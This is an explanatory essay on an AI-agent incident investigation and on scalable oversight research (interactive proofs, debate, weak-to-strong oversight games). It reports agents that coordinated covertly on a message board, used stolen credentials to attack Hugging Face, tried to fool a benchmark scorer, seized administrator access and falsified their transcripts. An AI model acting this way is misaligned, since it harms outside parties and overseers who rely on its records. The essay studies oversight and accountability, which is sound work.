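The investigators' main records were a copy of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts, each with the actions and written reasoning of a single agent. The board had 1.2 million entries. About 87% of them were fragments of some 5,900 files, because the agents had to cut files into pieces to post them. The rest included roughly 63,000 messages.

Reading the 63,000 messages was almost feasible, since at ten seconds each it would take one person 175 hours, or 22 working days. But the messages were terse and full of private abbreviations, and the investigators often couldn't understand one without seeing what the agent that wrote it had been doing. For that they had to consult the transcripts, many of which ran to millions of tokens. Even if the transcripts averaged only one million tokens, the total was 1.3 billion, and a person reading five tokens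 a second for eight hours a day would need about 25 years to read them all.

OpenAI eventually let the investigators process up to 400 million tokens a minute with GPT-5.6 Sol, enough to read 1.3 billion tokens in just over three minutes. OpenAI provided the computing they used for free. It was worth about $400,000, or around $300 per transcript.

Sol searched all the transcripts for 12 kinds of behaviour, such as taking part in the attack or tampering with records. It listed the relevant passages and rated each from 1 to 5. Another Sol agent then read the highest-rated passages and some chosen at random, and wrote up its conclusions. The figure of 700 attackers comes from one of these searches.

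The investigators themselves read many messages and parts of many transcripts, usually parts that Sol had picked out. They also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers. Sol's agents summarized the evidence in well over a thousand pages of analysis, which often failed to highlight the most important findings. The investigators did not have time to read much of what some of the searches produced.

### Checking Sol's work

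Some of Sol's work was easy to check because there was a right answer. The transcripts recorded when each agent started and stopped but not when it took each action, so Sol's agents built a method to estimate those times from moments when an agent saw a clock. The investigators tested it by hiding about 139,000 known times, one at a time, and estimating each from its neighbours. Half of the estimates were within 12 seconds and 99.8% were within five minutes, though the worst was about nine hours off. OpenAI also supplied the true times of 20 actions, and the estimates for those were within a few minutes.

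Judgements about what a passage meant were harder to check. Wijk and colleagues found that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code, with a description that made the change look harmless. Sol's account didn't make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators asked a second analysis agent to review the case, and it replied that the first account might have made the behaviour sound too worrying. Other mistakes were more obvious. One agent left a large amount of data out of a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

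Sol was also one of the two models involved in the incident, and 122 of the transcripts came from agents running on it. The investigators say they can't rule out that Sol lied to them or deliberately slanted its analysis, especially since reading about agents that helped each other might have encouraged it to do the same. They noticed no lies, but aren't confident they would have noticed if there were any.

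Spot checks are better at catching false statements than omissions, because they cover only passages that Sol mentioned. Reading passages at random would catch omissions, but only common ones. Even if 300 random passages of 1,000 tokens revealed none, by the 3/n rule there could still be up to about 13,000 among the 1.3 million passages in the transcripts. A model from another developer would have been a useful second reader, though it might have missed some of the same things.

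The investigators think a human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of Sol's errors. But they also think an investigation like this would have been completely infeasible in six days without Sol.

### Finding out what was missing

The investigators depended on OpenAI for records, so they needed to estimate how much they hadn't been given. On their first two visits, they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They drew 100 messages from the board at random and looked for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages were about the attack on Hugging Face, and Sol could match only three of those to the agents that wrote them. OpenAI repeated the test on about 300 messages and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

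OpenAI then ran a simpler search for any agent that had interacted with the board, and collected nearly 1,200 transcripts. This time, Sol traced 93 of 100 random messages to the exact actions that had posted them, and six more to their probable authors. It could not trace the last one.

One failure in 100 means, with 95% confidence, that agents missing from the collection wrote fewer than about 5% of the messages. As with other random checks, the amount of work doesn't grow with the size of the incident, but the result depends on Sol having matched messages to authors honestly and correctly. The result also covers only the main board, which OpenAI estimates held at least 95% of the unauthorised communication that went through the package store.

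The gaps had caused misunderstandings. Agents often mentioned "PHASEONE", which the investigators at first took for a phase of a joint project. With the fuller collection, they realised that it was usually the name of an agent that had coordinated much of the work.

### Transcripts that agents had falsified

At least 96 of the transcripts, or about 7%, contain falsified records. A transcript normally shows each command an agent gives and the result that comes back. Some agents learned to make the transcript show a false result, and later to make it show a different command from the one that ran. In one test, a command that should have returned the word REAL returned SPOOFTEST.

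The agents' reasoning indicates that they wanted to fool the scorer, not human investigators. They had worked out the flags by a forbidden shortcut, and they had read in the ExploitGym paper that a scorer would check how they had found them. OpenAI's version of the test did not include this check, so the agents could have submitted the flags and passed.

All the falsification the investigators found was small in scale and easy to recognise, and setting it up left traces in the same transcript. A search for agents planning to disguise their written reasoning found none. However, the count of 96 is a minimum, because the search that produced it missed some cases the investigators knew about from elsewhere, including one by the agent that had started the message board.

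A count like this can only include falsifications that someone can detect. Wijk and colleagues argue that there is a large gap between these crude tests and a falsification that removes all evidence of itself, and that they would have expected to see attempts of intermediate quality. The argument is reasonable, but it assumes that Sol would have recognised and reported those attempts.

After this, an overseer can't assume the other 93% of transcripts are accurate just because nobody has found a problem in them. Comparing them with records that the agents couldn't easily change gives better evidence. Tracing messages to their authors partly provided such a check, because the board and the transcripts were separate records and an agent would have had to alter both to hide a message completely. The board may have been altered too, because agents had gained administrator access to the system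 that stored it by the time OpenAI copied it on 20 July. The investigators saw agents try to delete messages but never saw them succeed, and they think it unlikely that anyone changed the copy in an important way.

Records kept by another company are harder still for an agent to alter. According to OpenAI's technical report, its staff connected the two investigations on 20 July after finding Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with a third company. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials because of the attack, and that its own investigation had turned up the address of OpenAI's package store. A few matching strings were enough to support the targeted claim that OpenAI's agents had been involved, but finding out what 1,200 agents did, and why, took the other 1.3 billion tokens.

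### 719,400 pairs and one message board

With 1,200 agents there are 1,200 × 1,199 ÷ 2 = 719,400 pairs. Doubling the number of agents to 2,400 gives 2,878,800 pairs, about four times as many. If an overseer had to check every pair for signs of cooperation, the work would grow much faster than the number of agents.

The agents in this incident left most of those pairs unused. They posted about 53 messages each, or one for every 11 pairs overall. They posted nearly all of them in one place, so a single copy of the board captured most of the exchange. If each agent in a larger group still posted 53 messages, the record would grow only in proportion to the number of agents. But agents might well post more in a larger group.

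A copy of the board isn't enough to work out who influenced whom, because every message can have many readers. With 63,000 messages and 1,199 possible readers each, there are about 76 million possible readings. Rather than examine them all, the investigators used Sol to go through each transcript section by section and pick out the five most important messages the agent had written and the ten most important it had read. They then matched the two lists across agents. This work grows with the length of the transcripts, not the number of possible readings. The result was approximate. It contained about 110,000 seemingly different messages, more than the agents had posted, probably in large part because it included failed attempts to post.

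The way the agents organised themselves also made the investigation easier. The coordinator that the investigators had mistaken for a project phase sent out about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Of 30 randomly chosen agents, nine had at some point received work that originated with it. Investigators could therefore learn a good deal about the other agents by following a few coordinators. If the agents had divided the work among themselves without coordinators, their actions would be harder to reconstruct.

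An overseer also has to know where to look. The agents had another message board five hours before the main one, in a different part of the package store, and some of them exchanged files through outside services. An overseer can't calculate how many places agents might leave a note. The channel was easy to find in the transcripts because the agents wrote about it openly and with great excitement. If future agents say less in their reasoning, an overseer may have to compare the behaviour of many agents to notice that they are cooperating.

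### Where OpenAI's account differs

OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August, the same day as the outside investigators' report. The two reports mostly agree about the attack, but the outside report concentrates on 7 to 13 July, while OpenAI's starts on 8 May and includes several missed opportunities to stop the agents.

Agents left their first note in the package store on 12 May, during training. Around 26 May, a team at OpenAI saw an agent using a message board and getting unauthorised access to the internet. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym test whose agents were using the store as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, after the store broke down under heavy use, staff found that agents had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses it had found and resumed testing on 7 July. OpenAI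 says the leaders responsible for the response didn't realise at that point that the message board existed or why the communication mattered.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) notes that the incident raises the question of whether safeguards can keep pace with more capable models. But in late May and June, the volume of data doesn't seem to have been the main obstacle. Six weeks before the attack, some people at OpenAI knew the crucial fact, which can be stated in one sentence. Either it didn't reach the people who could have acted on it, or they didn't see its importance.

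OpenAI has since changed its rule for the most severe alerts. According to *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026), responders should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. They no longer have to understand what the agents are doing before stopping them, but some harmless work will be stopped too.

The reports differ somewhat on why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI calls looking up solutions a primary driver, but also describes agents that already had the right flag and kept going because of the imagined check. Wijk and colleagues put more weight on the second explanation and conclude that the agents were mostly trying to learn how the scorer worked. The difference matters for prevention, because hiding the solutions better would do little to stop agents trying to tamper with the scoring.

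OpenAI and the outside investigators also differ on how many Hugging Face credentials one agent found on 10 July. The investigators say two, and OpenAI says 14. The difference changes little about the incident, but a long chain of AI summaries could easily get this kind of detail wrong.

The outside investigators cite ExploitGym's estimate that 30–40% of its targets can't be exploited in the intended way. OpenAI reports that its models had never got a correct answer on 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. If the estimate and the count of 198 are both right, at least 70 or so of the tasks that were impossible to solve as intended had received a correct answer at some point. Presumably a model had found the flag by another route, which OpenAI's scorer didn't check for. High scores on those tasks would then have been evidence of cheating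 that people could see without reading a transcript.

OpenAI's most important claim about oversight is that its current monitor of written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. This is plausible, given how openly the agents wrote. But OpenAI had used the incident to improve the monitor's detection of this kind of behaviour, so the result partly reflects hindsight. A fairer test would use different incidents and report how many false alarms the monitor raised. The outside investigators couldn't evaluate the claim because their work didn't cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards.

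### Who set the terms

OpenAI decided which dates the outside investigation would cover and agreed seven questions with the investigators. They were about what the agents did, how they reasoned and whether they cooperated or hid their actions. One question, about whether the benchmark had contributed to the behaviour, was OpenAI's addition. The investigators were not to examine whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, or how training had produced the behaviour. They couldn't run the internal research model that powered about 95% of the agents. OpenAI had cut off access to it after the incident and said its own researchers couldn't use it either.

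OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, compared with over 100 in the investigators' private version, and removed some context about how the research model was trained. OpenAI's own report discloses, though, that this training was meant to make the model more persistent and better at collaborating with other agents, which is highly relevant to what happened.

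Critics objected that an investigation on these terms shouldn't be called independent. The company under investigation chose the scope, supplied the evidence, edited the result and could decline to invite anyone next time. Some thought the investigators should have withdrawn when they learned that the agents had begun cooperating before the period under study. Others wanted companies to be legally required to give investigators the kind of access and editorial freedom that official investigators have after an air crash.

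Wijk and colleagues are open about much of this. They say METR depends on good working relationships with AI companies, that they worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this influenced some of their judgement calls. They accepted free computing but no payment. They stand by their conclusions and say that, apart from the redactions they mark, OpenAI removed nothing important to them. They praise OpenAI for inviting them back twice and answering their questions.

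The redactions seem less of a problem than the scope. The published report contains plenty that embarrasses OpenAI, which suggests the company didn't use its veto very aggressively. But even a fully candid account of one week in July can't show whether the same thing was happening elsewhere. The second and third visits show how much this kind of investigation depends on the company's goodwill. The investigators asked for broader data on 3 August, and OpenAI at first preferred to go ahead without it because collecting it would take too long. It provided most of what they wanted only after the random sample had shown how much was missing.

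### Root causes, embedded evaluators and yearly audits

METR wants investigations to go further than this one did. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has asked AI companies to record such incidents systematically and to have independent researchers lead, or at least review, a deeper investigation of the worst ones. In May, METR had published a study of 44 incidents in which agents at major developers acted against their users' intentions.

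Investigators looking for the root cause would need to find out which parts of training reinforced the behaviour and whether the company's planned remedy would remove it. METR wants them to be able to run the models, interview staff and search the training data with AI classifiers. Ideally, they would also retrain a model without some of its data to see whether the behaviour disappears. The amount of computing needed would then depend on the scale of training as well as the size of the incident. Repeating a full training run could take about as much computing as the original, so an outside investigator would need a great deal of help from the company. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months.

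OpenAI has done some of this work itself. In a training run that contributed to the research model, it found that complex cheating and severe cases of unauthorised communication between agents both became more common as training went on. Outsiders haven't checked these findings, which came from monitors that OpenAI ran over its own training records.

Having investigators in place before anything happens can shorten an investigation. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside an AI company. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised to match this. By early October, neither company seemed to have published any findings from such evaluators, so it was too early to tell what the evaluators would be allowed to see or say.

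The July investigation suggests what embedded evaluators could add. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt received the full copy of the message board only late on the last day of their first visit, and a nearly complete set of transcripts two weeks later. An evaluator who already knew which records OpenAI keeps could have asked for the right ones at once. One who saw security alerts as they came in might also have questioned the decision of 27 June. But embedded evaluators would depend on the company's goodwill every day, so they would have a greater need than visitors for a right to publish.

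From 2028, Illinois will require AI developers covered by its law to undergo annual independent audits. Developers are releasing new models more often than that. OpenAI released Sol's successor, Astra, eight days after the reports on the incident came out. Anthropic published safety documentation for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and released Fable 5.1 on 1 September. If a developer replaces its leading model every three months, a yearly audit that tests only the current model will miss three of every four models.

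Audits can also miss incidents because of timing. Agents left their first note in OpenAI's package store 68 days before the alert that exposed them. An auditor who visited on a random day of the year would have had a 19% chance of arriving during those 68 days, and less than a 1% chance of arriving during the three-day attack.

An annual audit can do better if it examines how the company works and what it has recorded over the year. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) likewise finds that, for risks from misaligned AI, periodic assessments of a whole company look much more promising than assessments of a single model at its public release. An auditor can ask whether monitors run on every internal test and whether agents can alter their own logs, and both questions stay relevant when one model replaces another. The auditor could also draw a random sample of the year's alerts and find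 out what staff did about each one. Sampling the alert of 27 June would have been useful if OpenAI had kept the records and somebody had asked why the test went on.

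## Checking an answer without redoing the work

The investigators of the July incident couldn't have read 1.3 billion tokens without Sol, but they had no reliable way to check most of its output. In some areas of mathematics, checking an answer takes far less work than finding it, even if the checker doesn't trust whoever found it. If the same were true of claims about AI systems, an overseer could be much smaller than the system it oversees.

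Matrix multiplication is a simple example. A matrix is a table of numbers, and multiplying two matrices with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns takes 1,000³, or a billion, multiplications by the schoolbook method. Suppose someone claims that the product of matrices A and B is C. Freivalds's test can check this without repeating the calculation. The checker picks a random list r of 1,000 zeros and ones, multiplies B by r, multiplies A by the result, and compares the final list with C times r. Each of these three products of a matrix and a list takes a million multiplications, so the check takes 3 million instead of another billion.

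If C is right, the two results always match. If C has a wrong entry, they differ for at least half of all possible lists. This is because switching the digit that multiplies the wrong entry from 0 to 1, or back, changes the gap between the two results in that entry's row, so the gap can't be zero both before and after the switch. Twenty checks with fresh random lists therefore take 60 million multiplications and have less than a one-in-a-million chance of missing an error (at most 1 in 2^20).

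The saving grows with the size of the matrices. With 10,000 rows and columns, recomputing takes a trillion multiplications and 20 checks take 6 billion, so the saving rises from about 17-fold to 167-fold. But whoever calculated C must not know the random lists in advance, because they could then easily construct a wrong C that passes the checks.

Most of the arithmetic in a neural network is matrix multiplication, so an auditor could use Freivalds's test to confirm that a company had run a particular model on a large batch of inputs, with some allowance for rounding. The test wouldn't show whether the outputs were good.

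### Proving that a program never fails

In an interactive proof, a checker with limited computing power, called the verifier, questions a powerful but untrusted prover. In 1992, Adi Shamir published a proof that the problems whose answers a verifier can check this way in a reasonable time are exactly those that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes (IP = PSPACE). Here, "reasonable" means growing no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) points out that the verifier can therefore check computations that may take exponentially long.

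The main technique also works on the program with 30 on/off settings. Suppose a formula gives 1 for every configuration that fails and 0 for every other. Its sum over all configurations is the number that fail, so the program never fails if and only if the sum is 0. Black-box testing would take 2^30 runs to establish this, but an interactive proof takes 30 short rounds.

For example, suppose the program has two settings, x and y, each 1 when on and 0 when off, and fails only when x is on and y is off. The formula is x(1 − y), and its total over the four configurations is 1. A dishonest prover claims the total is 0.

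The verifier first asks for the sum over y, as a formula in x. The true answer is x, but its values at 0 and 1 add up to 1, which contradicts the prover's claim, so the prover must send something false, such as the constant 0. The verifier picks a random number, say 5, and asks for a formula in y with x fixed at 5. The true formula is 5(1 − y), whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 5. To match the constant 0, the prover needs values that add up to 0, so it sends another false formula, 5 − 10y. The verifier picks another random number, say 3, for which the prover's formula gives −25. The verifier then computes the original formula at x = 5 and y = 3, gets −10 instead of −25, and rejects the claim.

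Two different straight lines cross at most once, so a false formula is very unlikely to agree with the true one at a random number. If the verifier chooses from a billion billion numbers, the chance of a match is negligible unless the failure formula is enormous. The prover may have to go through all billion configurations, but the verifier evaluates the failure formula just once, and a thirty-first setting adds only one round. Rice's theorem doesn't rule out this check because the number of configurations is finite.

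### Three bits of a long proof

The PCP (probabilistically checkable proof) theorem applies to any problem whose solutions a computer can check in a reasonable time. A prover can encode such a solution as a written proof, and a verifier can get some evidence about whether the solution is correct by reading only three randomly chosen bits of the proof.

A single wrong line can invalidate an ordinary proof, and someone who reads three lines out of a million will almost certainly miss it. The encoding spreads every error widely. For example, two strings of 20 bits may differ in only one place, so comparing one random bit finds the difference one time in 20. But suppose each string is replaced by a list that records, for every possible group of positions, whether the string has an odd or even number of 1s there. The lists for two different strings disagree on exactly half of their entries, so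 comparing one random entry finds the difference half the time. This code turns 20 bits into about a million. The encodings behind the PCP theorem are much more compact, but still longer than the original proof.

Suppose checking three bits of a false proof exposes it 10% of the time. Repeating the check 132 times reduces the chance of missing it to below one in a million. That means reading 396 bits, whether the proof has a thousand bits or a trillion.

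In return, the prover has to do the encoding, and both sides need a formal statement of the claim. Some claims that matter to auditors are already formal. One is a network's accuracy on a precisely defined task, and having that formal claim made the compact proofs for small transformers possible. Another is that the model answering customers is the one the auditors examined. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) note in *How to Avoid Debate* that short proofs of correct computation, secure against cheaters with limited computing power, are already widely used in practice.

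Nobody has a formula for whether a legal contract is fair, so deciding whether one is fair depends on human judgement. Researchers model human judgement as a black box that answers questions without revealing how it works. According to Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, both IP = PSPACE and the PCP theorem are false for computations that consult a black box. This may be because the verifier needs values that a black box can't provide. In the example with two settings, it needed the formula's value at x = 5, although a setting can only be on or off. A person can judge a contract with or without a certain clause, but not one in which the clause has the value 5.

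### Two models argue before a judge

Adding a second prover avoids this problem. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training two AI models to argue against each other in a zero-sum game before a human judge. Both models see a question and give their answers, then take turns making short statements. The judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information.

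Suppose Alice claims that there are seven prime numbers from 1 to 16. There are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), and Bob disputes her count. The debate might go like this:

1. Alice has to split her total, and says there are four primes from 1 to 8 and three from 9 to 16. Bob challenges the second count.
2. Alice says there are two from 9 to 12 and one from 13 to 16. Bob challenges the first count.
3. Alice says there is one from 9 to 10 and one from 11 to 12. Bob again challenges the first count.
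4. Alice says that 9 is prime and 10 isn't. Bob challenges the claim about 9.
5. The judge divides 9 by 3, and Bob wins.

If Alice had said six, she could have answered every challenge truthfully and won. A count up to a million would take about 20 splits and a count up to a billion about 30, and the judge would still need to check whether just one number is prime.

Less formal debates can narrow to a single point in the same way. In an example from Irving and colleagues, Alice recommends a holiday in Alaska and Bob prefers Bali. Alice objects that the passport needed for Bali won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited one takes two weeks. The judge has to settle only the last point and never sees a full list of each place's merits.

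Irving and colleagues proved that a judge with limited time can settle any problem in PSPACE by judging a debate between two perfect players. Unlike Shamir's theorem, this result still holds if the judge is a black box. In a first experiment, the judge was a program that recognised handwritten digits from a few pixels chosen by two debaters. With six pixels, debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

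The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues regard as an empirical question. In the prime-counting debate, refuting Alice was easy only because Bob could count the primes himself.

### Lies that nobody can locate

Suppose Alice claims that a 617-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. She splits the numbers from 2 up to the number's square root into ten ranges and says that none of them contains a factor. Bob can quickly find out with a standard test that the number isn't prime, so he knows that one of Alice's ten statements is false. But he can't tell which without finding a factor, and no known method does that in a reasonable time. If he guesses, he will probably pick a true statement and lose.

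Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described this as the obfuscated arguments problem in 2020, after it had come up in experiments with debate. Alice only needs an argument with so many difficult parts that Bob can't find the flaw, and she doesn't need to know where it is herself.

Doubly-efficient debate, which Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras introduced in 2023, avoids the problem by requiring Alice to write out every step of her argument in a form that people could check. Bob then names one step he thinks is wrong, and a person judges only that step. An honest debater needs only a reasonable amount of computing power, even against an opponent with unlimited power. The number of human judgements stays constant as the argument gets longer, so in principle people could check a whole contract by reading a few sentences.

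This method assumes that a complete argument exists that people could check, and that the models can write it out and predict human judgements accurately. Because people don't always give the same answer, it also assumes that if their answers shifted by one percentage point, the probability of the final conclusion would shift by at most K points, for some small number K. The number of human answers needed is proportional to K². With K = 1, the constants in the published protocol imply about 20 million human answers to a single disputed question. Better constants are probably possible, but even a constant number of judgements can be far too many.

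### Estimating where the flaw might be

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes Bob's job so that Alice doesn't have to write out everything. Alice still splits her claim into smaller ones, but Bob only has to estimate how likely each is to be true. Alice then picks one of his estimates and says whether it is too high or too low. They repeat this on that smaller claim, and at the end a person judges a claim simple enough to check directly. When Alice is right about the direction of Bob's error, she gets a reward proportional to its size.

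In the example with the 617-digit number, Bob can say that exactly one of the ten statements is false and give each a 90% chance of being true. This lets him reject Alice's conclusion without finding the flaw. Alice doesn't know where the factor is either, so whichever range she picks probably doesn't contain it. If it doesn't, the correct estimate is 100%, and Bob is off by only ten percentage points. If she then splits that range into ten, his next estimates will be off by about one point, so she gains very little.

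But Bob could use the same tactic against a true argument, so the protocol works only for stable arguments, in which small doubts about the parts can't add up to a large doubt about the whole. In such an argument, if each part has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong, for some small number ρ. For example, if two-thirds of studies find that a drug works, the claim that most studies do has ρ = 4, however many studies there are. A chain of 1,000 steps that all have to be right has ρ = 1,000, because a 0.1% doubt about each step could add up to certainty that one of them is wrong.

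Alice loses if she can find only unstable arguments for a true claim. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues accept this because it errs on the side of safety, and they suggest formal proofs for claims that need long chains of exact steps. Their guarantee covers only the average over many questions, so the judge may still be wrong about any particular one.

Bob's computing costs could be another obstacle. The bound in the theorem includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of parts in each split. With four parts this is 4,096, and with ten it is about a billion. But the method saves much work compared with checking the full argument only if ρ is well below q, so an argument with ρ = 4 needs more than four parts. Real debaters may need far less computing power than the bound allows. (The July 2026 revision also corrects an error in the original main theorem, which came from the definition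 of stability.)

Chen and colleagues object that debate needs two models of equal ability, one of which is truthful. They show that a single prover is enough if the conclusion is robust, meaning it stays the same when a small fraction of the human judgements behind it are wrong. For example, a conclusion might depend on 10,000 judgements and change only if more than 1% are wrong. If the prover falsified enough judgements to change it, a verifier who checked 300 at random would catch at least one false judgement 95% of the time. Chen and colleagues' protocols also have to establish that the prover asked the right questions and combined the answers correctly.

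Not every computation has such a shortcut. Chen and colleagues cite a proof that if a conclusion depends on every answer being right, the verifier may have to check them all. A black-box tester faces the same difficulty with a program that fails in just one of a billion configurations.

### Four games between unequal models

These theorems don't show how well a weak AI model can oversee a strong one in practice. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025) measured this with four games in which an overseer, called the Guard, plays against an opponent, called Houdini, that tries to defeat oversight.

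They measured the capability gap in Elo points, a rating system from chess in which a 400-point lead means ten expected wins for every loss. Each model's general rating came from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' answers. Engels and colleagues then rated the models separately as Guards and Houdinis in each game, and fitted lines that relate skill in the game to general ability. From these lines they estimated how often oversight would succeed if the strongest Houdini were 400 points ahead of the first Guard in general ability:

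| Game | What the Houdini does | Estimated success of oversight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mafia | Hides its role from five other players | 13.5% |
| Debate | Argues one side of a question before a judge | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Plants a hidden fault in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Tries to escape from a fictional AI company | 9.4% |

Debate's 51.7% is only slightly better than the 50% a judge would get by guessing. The result for a gap of 400 points is also an extrapolation, because the ratings of the tested models span only 274 points.

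The estimates cover nested oversight, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. This can work better than a single large step, but every step has to succeed. If three independent steps each succeed 80% of the time, all three succeed only 51% of the time. In practice the steps may depend on one another, and Engels and colleagues note that this could make errors grow or shrink along the chain.

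The trends are more encouraging. In Mafia, Debate and Wargames, skill as a Guard rose faster with general ability than skill as a Houdini did. If that continued, a fixed gap in general ability would become easier to manage as both sides improved. Backdoor Code showed the opposite pattern, but mainly because stronger models were better at planting faults that worked. Their working faults were no harder to spot. These results all come from models available in early 2025, which were following instructions to deceive.

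### Debate experiments in 2026

Many debate experiments compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises experiments from 2023 and 2024 in which judges were more accurate with debate than with a consultant who had to defend the wrong answer half the time. In some of those experiments, the debaters could see a text that the judge couldn't, so part of the benefit may have come from quoting it.

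In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) removed both advantages. One model solved a programming problem or a visual puzzle and defended its solution, and a critic could agree or disagree. A weaker model that could see the problem and the solution then judged whether the solution was correct. In three of five pairings of models, adding the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 percentage points, on a measure that gives equal weight to right and wrong solutions. In the other two, it made no significant difference.

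Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge checked the criticism instead of merely summarising it. Elasky and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis because they had only five pairings. They also found that removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference, so a single independent critique provided most of the benefit. The theorems rely on many rounds of narrowing a dispute down, and these experiments hardly tested that process. The models were also not trained to debate, and rebuttals might matter more if they were.

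Debate may help people more than it helps weak models. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate little-known scientific and technological topics. Human judges chose the true statement out of two 41.3% of the time before reading a debate and 57.6% afterwards. Consultancy brought no improvement. Among the AI judges, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although the fall could be due to chance.

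An improvement of 16 points is substantial, but Carro and colleagues had chosen judges so that about half began with a false belief about the topic. After the debate, more than four in ten were still wrong. Based on the percentages, there were probably about 92 judges, too few to be confident that 57.6% is better than chance. Combining several people's votes, weighted by confidence, did better, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

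Carro and colleagues also cite recent studies that used debate to train models, as Irving and colleagues originally proposed. One found that models trained this way exploited flawed rewards less than models trained with standard AI feedback. In another, the debaters got better at mathematics but also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

### Can anyone prove that a model has no harmful aim?

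A claim like "no prompt of up to 100 words makes this model output this exact sentence" is formal, because the model's weights and the sentence are precisely defined. An interactive proof of it exists in principle, but the theorem assumes a prover with unlimited time, and there are more possible prompts than any real prover could go through.

The claim "This model has no harmful aim" isn't formal, because nobody has yet defined "harmful" or "aim" in terms of a network's weights. An auditor could use a formal claim instead, such as that the model never sends its own weights to an outside address. But a proof would cover only that claim, so a model with a harmful aim might still pass.

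Debate can handle the informal claim because the judge is a person. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a version in which the debaters use interpretability tools on each other and win by presenting evidence of dangerous reasoning. If a model has a harmful aim and its opponent finds clear evidence of it, the judge may need to look at only one short passage or a few features. But if neither debater can find the evidence, the judge hears a plausible defence and no specific objection. The debaters might also cooperate to deceive the judge, which Engels and colleagues mention as a limitation of their setup.

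The claim also seems not to fit the theorems that allow for uncertain human judgement, which require that a few errors can't change the conclusion. A model can behave well a billion times and still have a harmful aim that one rare situation would reveal, so the conclusion may depend on a single observation. In prover-estimator debate, an honest model might then lose even though it has no harmful aim. That result is safer than a false assurance, but it would tell a company little about whether to release the model.

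*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, 2025) makes a claim that fits the theorems better. It considers an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for instance by producing false results. The sketch argues that the agent has become good at debate, that this makes it mostly honest, that it will stay honest in use because training continues, and that its work can tolerate some errors. The theorems mainly support the step from good debating to honesty, and the other steps need separate evidence. Tolerance for errors makes the overall claim more robust, because other researchers can repeat an experiment if one result is false. An agent that could do irreversible damage with a single action would need a different argument.
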